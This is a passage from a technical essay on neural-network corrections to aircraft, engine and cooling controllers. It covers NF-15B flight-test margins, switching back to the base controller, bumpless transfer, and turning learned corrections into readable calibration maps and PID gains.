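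To imitate damage, the engineers changed how the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of attack. A multiplier of 1 was normal, and lower values made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the stability of the pitch loop with and without the network. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take before its oscillations stop dying out. The gain margin shows how much of its strength the loop can lose before it becomes unstable, given here as a percentage instead of in decibels:

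| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on | Loss of gain tolerated, network off | Loss of gain tolerated, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | Not flown | 7% | Not flown |

Where the network helped more, switching it off would have returned the pilot to a worse controller. With the network on, the margins were nearly the same at −1.50 as at −0.50, but turning off only the network at −1.50 would have immediately cut the phase margin from 46.3 to 17.4 degrees. At −1.75, the base controller alone had a gain margin of only 0.6 decibels, so a 7% loss of gain would have made the aircraft unstable. Bosworth reports no flights with the network at that setting.

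The network's weights did not settle either. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.50 without resetting them, they kept changing, and one reached its limit. The loop's gain kept rising, which improved the tracking but reduced a different safety margin, the one against high-frequency vibration. The network had no measurement of stability, so it would not have responded to the shrinking margin until oscillations appeared. The margins in the table are calculated with constant weights, a choice Bosworth calls somewhat arbitrary.

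### Flying with a jammed stabilator

The other simulated failure was harder for the network. The engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. When the pilot then pulled on the stick, the aircraft rolled more than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation and rated how easy it was to hold a precise position, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10. Ratings below 4 count as good, and a 7 indicates major deficiencies:

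| Frozen position | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A found the network slightly helpful or neutral. For pilot B, the network made the aircraft handle worse, because the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other and the aircraft started to rock from side to side. Switching the network off would have remedied this, since the base controller alone was clearly better for pilot B.

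Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to one weight, which fed the roll command into the pitch controls. Setting it to zero in a model of the aircraft removed the odd roll response but brought back some of the unwanted coupling between roll and pitch. Raising another weight, which scaled the roll command, would also have fixed the problem. The network never raised it because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone and so did not count as errors. The engineers could work this out because each weight had a known meaning, but they probably could not have done so with 140,000 weights.

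A redesigned network did better in the flight tests that Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating for precise formation flying, where lower is better, was 4 without a network, 5 with the original network and 3 with the new one. In turns from one bank angle to another, the new network cut the largest roll-rate error from about 14 to 7 degrees a second.

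They also explain why the original network drifted towards ever higher gain. One of its inputs was the output of the PID controller, which rose and fell with the same error that drove the learning, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction only. A delay of about 50 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer added errors that no weight could remove, and the weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillations produced further errors, which made the weight grow faster. The new network did not receive the PID output.

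### What the switch-off tests covered

Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the pilots also tested the fallback by deliberately disengaging the system during tight turns and rolls, and that the aircraft's reaction was benign each time. According to Bosworth's project slides, *F-15 IFCS*, the safety monitors disengaged the system only after very aggressive pilot inputs. These automatic disengagements caused no harm here, but they mean that the network was most likely to switch off while the pilot was manoeuvring hardest.

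This is good evidence for the fourth premise, with two reservations. The team ruled out larger stabilator failures because a return to the "baseline aircraft" would have caused too violent a jolt, so the tests cover only failures from which switching off was already expected to be safe. The phrase "baseline aircraft" also suggests that disengaging the system removed the simulated failure as well as the network. If so, the pilot got back a healthy aircraft under its conventional control laws, whereas disengaging the system after a real failure would restore those laws but leave the stabilator jammed.

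### Why the base controller may fail to take over

Real damage also undermines the Simplex guarantee. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that engineers calculate the safe region from a model of the intact machine. If a damaged wheel adds friction to a cart that balances a pole, the calculated region may no longer be safe and the verified controller may no longer suit the cart. Their design adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from its model, and it switches to a backup controller built to tolerate such changes when the estimate crosses a threshold or the machine is about to leave the safe region. The proof needs known bounds on the damage and assumes that no sensor or actuator has failed, so it does not cover a jammed stabilator or the false readings that triggered MCAS. A learned correction may also have hidden the change by compensating for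 it.

The base controller can also change in ways that make it a weaker fallback, as happened on the NF-15B. Early versions of its controller had high gains and coped with simulated failures with little help from the network. Those gains risked shaking the aircraft's structure, so the engineers lowered them. Bomben and colleagues report that failures then became much harder to cope with, and that the aircraft needed the network far more.

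The same thing could easily happen in the server hall. Suppose an engineer lowers the base controller's gain from 20 to 5 points per degree to reduce wear. When the network adds 10 points during a surge of d = 2, the hall stays exactly at its setpoint with either gain, so the change seems harmless. Without the network, the same surge would warm the hall by 1 degree with the new gain, compared with 0.4 degrees with the old one.

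Switching the network off can cause a disturbance if the base controller's integral term has adjusted to the network's correction. Suppose the hall's integral term takes about half an hour to adjust, and it has gradually subtracted 10 points to cancel a mistaken correction of +10, which no longer affects the temperature. When an operator spots the mistake and switches the network off, the hall is immediately 10 points short of cooling, and the temperature climbs by about 0.35 degrees before the integral term readjusts.

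Bosworth explains that one of the weights in the NF-15B's network supplied a constant command that "unloads" the integrator in the pitch loop. After a failure, some of the steady deflection that kept the aircraft in trim therefore came from the network rather than the integrator. Switching off only the network would have removed that part, and the pilot would have had to hold the aircraft steady while the integrator built it up again.

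Operators can also gain or lose skill at working without the correction. Pilot A first flew with the jammed stabilator and no network early in the programme. He rated the aircraft 6 for large corrections and 5 for precise ones, and said it was unpredictable in pitch. On a later flight with the same failure, both ratings improved to 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes attribute the change to familiarity, and found that the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. One pilot's ratings on two days are weak evidence, but they suggest that practice helped at least as much as the network. An operator who has always worked with the correction on will lack that practice when it goes off.

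### Keeping the fallback usable

When switching the correction off, engineers can add its last value to the integral term. In the server hall, adding −10 to the integral term's +10 gives zero, so neither the total command nor the temperature changes. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. It suits a correction that has been steady for some time. If a sensor failed a minute ago and the correction jumped from 0 to −10, the transfer would store the mistake in the base controller, so the software should use the value from before the jump instead.

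The correction can also be faded out. If the network's +10 points shrink to zero over an hour instead of at once, the integral term has time to adjust, and the temperature rises by about 0.17 degrees instead of 0.35. But a slow fade lets a faulty network influence the machine for the whole hour. It can also be dangerous where mixing two good commands produces a bad one. For example, if a vehicle's base controller steers left around an obstacle (−1) and a correction of +2 makes it pass on the right instead (+1), then halfway through the fade the command is zero and the vehicle drives straight at the obstacle. Jäger and colleagues give a related reason for preferring a clean switch, which is that blended controllers can counteract each other and are hard to prove safe.

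Regular runs on the base controller alone would reveal most of the other problems. The NF-15B team flew each level of instability without the network before trying it with the network on. In the server hall, an operator could switch the network off for an hour each month and compare the temperature with the prediction. The test has to include a load surge, because on a quiet day the hall stays at its setpoint whatever the gain. With d = 2, a rise of 0.4 degrees would confirm that the base controller still works as designed, and a rise of 1 degree would reveal the lowered gain. The operators would also get some practice, although Bomben and colleagues warn that pilots who worked up to larger failures through smaller ones got used to them. They recommend guest pilots for an honest first impression, and a plant could ask a different operator to run each test.

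A monthly test is riskier on a machine that cannot run on the base controller for long, such as an aircraft with 12 degrees of phase margin. Part of the practice then has to take place in a simulator, whose model must include the changes since the last test.

Engineers need to check the fallback again after installing new servers, replacing a cooling coil or changing a gain, because each alters the plant or the base controller for which the safe region was calculated. They also need to check it after widening the clip, because the network could then push the machine further before the monitor next runs. Under the scheme of Hobbs and colleagues, retraining the network does not require a new check, because the proof holds for any network.

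## Turning the learned correction back into readable settings

Engineers need a monitored fallback only while a network is running, so some designs use the learned correction temporarily. Engineers train it alongside the base controller, copy what it has learned into that controller's settings, and then remove it.

### Calibrating an engine map

*Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, by Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues, turns the learned correction back into readable settings for a diesel engine. The computer that controls a car's engine uses calibration maps, tables of numbers that engineers usually fill in through long rounds of testing. The map in this study sets how much air should enter the engine per stroke, given the engine speed and the amount of fuel injected. Too little air produces soot, while too much raises the combustion temperature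 and produces nitrogen oxides (NOx).

The procedure has five main steps:

1. The engineers find a way to add a correction to the map's output. Outsiders rarely have full access to the control unit's software, so they may have to repurpose an unused correction map. A small separate computer runs the network.
2. The network trains on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects a real control unit to a simulated engine and car. Each correction is only a fraction of the map's value.
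3. After every ten training iterations, the team runs a validation drive without the random variation that the network uses to explore.
4. The team takes the network with the best validation result and calculates its correction at each of the map's support points, the combinations of speed and fuel for which the map stores a value. It adds these corrections to the map permanently.
5. The team removes the network and, if necessary, trains a new one on top of the new map.

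Kampmeier and colleagues completed five rounds on the same seven-minute section of a standard driving cycle. This took 411 hours, of which 295 were simulated driving. They started from a poor map, and the engine emitted 3.5 to 4 grams of NOx per drive. The best network cut this to 1.05 grams, with 0.345 grams of soot. Its total reward was −570.6, slightly better than the −574.9 of the series calibration used in the production control unit.

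That result came with the network still running. The team describes the final map as comparable to the series calibration but "not necessarily superior", since it produced less NOx overall but more soot. The best network also produced higher NOx peaks than the series calibration during rapid changes. The reward penalises NOx, soot and errors in boost pressure. The team set the weights by hand, and a large enough weight on soot would put the series calibration ahead, so the 0.7% advantage means little. The more impressive result is that the procedure brought a poor map to roughly production standard with little manual work.

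Because each network explores only near the current map, it can get stuck at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists further away. The team suspects this happened in the last two rounds, when the reward began to fluctuate. Changing the permitted size of the correction may help.

Small corrections also add up over several rounds. By the fourth round, the air setpoint at part load had fallen to 60% of its original value. But engineers can inspect the map between rounds and stop. In this case they might have stopped after the third round, because the fourth hardly reduced NOx further and soot began to rise.

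### What gets lost between two cells

Suppose a map stores 400 milligrams of air per stroke at 1,500 revolutions per minute and 440 at 2,000, for the same amount of fuel. The network's corrections at these points are +12 and −6, and adding them gives 412 and 434. An engineer can read the new values, compare them with the old ones and test them before any car uses them.

Between support points, the control unit interpolates. At 1,750 revolutions the old map gives 420 and the new one 423, a correction of +3. If the network's correction peaks there at +20, the network would have asked for 440, and the new map misses 17 of the 20 milligrams:

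| Engine speed | Old map | Correction | Map plus network | New map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 400 | +12 | 412 | 412 |
| 1,750 | 420 (interpolated) | +20 | 440 | 423 (interpolated) |
| 2,000 | 440 | −6 | 434 | 434 |

An extra support point at 1,750 would solve this, if the control unit has room for one. Otherwise, engineers can fit the two stored values to all three speeds by least squares. This gives about 418 and 440, which cuts the error at the middle speed from 17 to 11 milligrams but adds an error of 6 at each end. Engineers can also drive the same test cycle with the network and with the new map to see whether the difference matters.

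Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, used software to set the cell boundaries. Their network learned to select gears without a base controller. They then trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about quantities such as vehicle speed, to imitate the network, and converted the tree into a table. A deeper tree imitates the network more closely but produces a larger table. Some trees outperformed the benchmark gear-shift logic and were still small enough for a manageable table.

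The team had first tried to learn a table directly, but this needed more training data than a network because each entry has to be learned separately. The table also could not generalise to situations missing from the training data. A temporary network is therefore useful even when the final product is a table. Laflamme and colleagues add that ISO 26262, the car industry's software safety standard, has no provisions for machine learning, which is one reason manufacturers still use tables.

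### Refitting the gains of a PID controller

For PID controllers, Kampmeier and colleagues propose searching for the gains that best imitate the base controller combined with the learned correction, but they tested only the version for maps. They expect some loss because the PID controller may be unable to reproduce everything the network did.

In the cooling loop, suppose the network has learned to add proportionally more cooling when the hall is unusually warm. A refit can change only the base controller's gain of 20 points per degree:

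| Temperature error | Base command | Correction | Total | Refit, all three errors equally common | Refit, 0.4 almost never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 2 | +1 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 0.2 degrees | 4 | +2 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 0.4 degrees | 8 | +6 | 14 | 13.5 | 12 |

If the three errors are equally common, the best gain is about 33.8. In a real log, the largest error would probably be rare, and the best gain would then be close to 30. That gain reproduces the correction almost perfectly on ordinary days but provides only 4 of its 6 points when the hall is warmest. Engineers can give rare states more weight in the refit, but this makes it somewhat less accurate in common ones.

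Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, calculate this kind of loss exactly for a controller judged one step at a time. A PID command is a weighted sum of three signals, so the best gains can be found by regressing the ideal command on those signals, and whatever the regression cannot fit is lost. In their example, the ideal command also contains the square of the error, which no choice of gains can reproduce. A controller with this extra term would have a cost function value 5.88% lower than that of the best PID controller.

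The best gains also depend on the conditions in the data. In the example, the best proportional gain is 0.5 when the errors are centred on zero, but about 0.36 when they are centred on 0.5. If the PID gains and the learned extra term are trained together in the second case, the proportional gain stays at 0.5 and the extra term compensates. Deleting the extra term would then leave the controller with the wrong gain, so engineers have to refit the gains after removing it.

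The same team tested longer runs on three families of simulated plants. Training a small network together with an already well-tuned PID controller lowered the cost by 1.9% to 3.5%. A later comparison with the PID controller tuned further on its own suggested that the network produced most of the improvement in two families, while better PID gains produced most of it in the third. A refit would therefore probably preserve most of the improvement only in the third family.

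### Letting the network change only the gains

Another approach keeps the network running but only lets it adjust the base controller's parameters, much as some weights in the NF-15B's network acted like changes to PID gains. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), a network that adjusts PID gains outperformed fixed gains in a test that included a setpoint outside the training range. *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026) limits each gain to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 for steering. These ranges keep each gain plausible, but they do not guarantee that the loop stays stable while the gains change.

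*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, by Cirrincione and Fagiolini, adds a stability condition. Euler-Lagrange systems are machines, such as robot arms, whose equations of motion follow from their energy. The base controller uses a model of the arm to calculate the torque for a desired movement, and its gains determine how strongly it reacts to errors. The network sets these gains from a short history of the arm's motion. The software permits only gains that make a learned, energy-like function V fall at a specified rate, and it replaces any others with the nearest permitted ones. The stability guarantee therefore depends on V, which is also a neural network.

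On a simulated two-joint arm, this reduced the tracking error by 51% to 55% compared with fixed gains when the effects of past friction faded within one or two seconds. When they lasted five seconds, the average reduction was 32%, and four of ten training runs failed. In those runs, the controller barely adapted to the load the arm was carrying.

The design responds to problems with an earlier one, which *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) describes in detail. In the earlier design, the network added torques directly. On a simulated seven-joint arm, the shield that altered unsafe commands was active about 70% of the time, so the network often did not determine the final command. Those runs had all resumed from a partly trained network. In a run that started afresh, the shield was active 36% of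 the time, so the size of the arm alone did not explain the higher rate. Tracking in that run was still 1.7% worse than with the base controller alone, which had an exact model of the arm and left the network nothing to correct.

For the newer design, *Temporal Attention* proves that a perfectly trained network would never trigger the shield, but it does not report how often a trained network did so. An engineer who sees a gain drop from 30 to 12 knows that the arm now reacts less strongly to errors, but explaining why the network output 12 is as hard as explaining any other learned output. If the gains depend mainly on one measured quantity, such as the load, engineers could store them in a table and remove this network too.

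### Corrections that need other inputs

A map or PID controller cannot reproduce a correction that depends on something it does not measure. Suppose the cooling loop's network measures the computing load and adds exactly the cooling that each surge needs, 5 points per degree of disturbance. The hall's temperature error is then always zero, so an engineer who tries to refit the proportional gain has no errors in the log to fit it to. The better solution is to add a readable term to the base controller that supplies 5 points of cooling for each degree of disturbance expected from the measured load.

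Maps can have more inputs, but their size grows quickly with each one. With ten support points per input, a map with two inputs has 100 values, one with three has 1,000 and one with four has 10,000. At some point, engineers can no longer check every value.

Kampmeier and colleagues avoided a mismatch by giving the network only the map's two inputs, engine speed and fuel. The network therefore cannot learn a correction that depends on anything else. If the engine in the two-cell example needs +20 when cold and +4 when warm, the average correction of +12 is wrong by 8 milligrams in both conditions, and nothing in the new map shows this. *Temporal Attention* proves a similar result for gains chosen only from the current position and speed. The more a hidden influence such as past friction varies, the greater the unavoidable loss.

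### Readable numbers without reasons

Once the network is removed, engineers can trace every air setpoint to a few stored values and the control unit's ordinary adjustments. They no longer have to predict what the network might do in an unfamiliar state, and they can fall back on the previous map. This removes more opacity than clipping does, because a clipped network still produces commands that nobody can explain.

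But the map does not record why 412 is better than 400. Engineers can sometimes work out the reason from the pattern. For example, the learned strategy sets a much lower air target when the driver lifts off the accelerator, which lets more exhaust gas back into the engine and reduces NOx. A change in a single cell may have no such explanation. The same is probably true of many numbers that experts tuned by hand, though engineers can at least ask those experts.

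The new numbers also reflect any gaps in the reward. Kampmeier and colleagues left out a stability term because they thought small corrections were unlikely to stall the engine. They also included no direct penalty for fuel consumption or exhaust temperature. Fuel use stayed almost the same in the tests, but reading the map alone would not have revealed a problem that appears only at high load.

The training drive averaged 37.6 kilometres an hour and was mostly at low and medium loads. Parts of the map that it rarely or never reached stayed almost unchanged. Leaving them alone protects rare conditions from untested corrections, but it also keeps the poor starting values there. Engineers can see which cells have not changed and plan drives that reach them, which would be much harder with a network.

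### When the plant changes too fast

The method works only if the plant changes slowly compared with the time needed to train, check and install new settings. The five rounds on the engine averaged about 82 hours each. If dirt reduces the server hall's cooling by one point a month, engineers have plenty of time to recalibrate, but they also need to update the simulator. Otherwise, the network will learn corrections for clean equipment.

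A surge in computing load takes only minutes, so a new calibration would come too late. If sensors measure the cause, engineers can prepare for it by adding an input to the map or a term to the controller. Fast changes that nobody measures are more difficult. For example, friction in a robot arm can change with temperature and lubrication, and a jammed control surface immediately changes how an aircraft responds. If the base controller's feedback cannot cope with such a change, the machine needs a controller that adapts while it runs.
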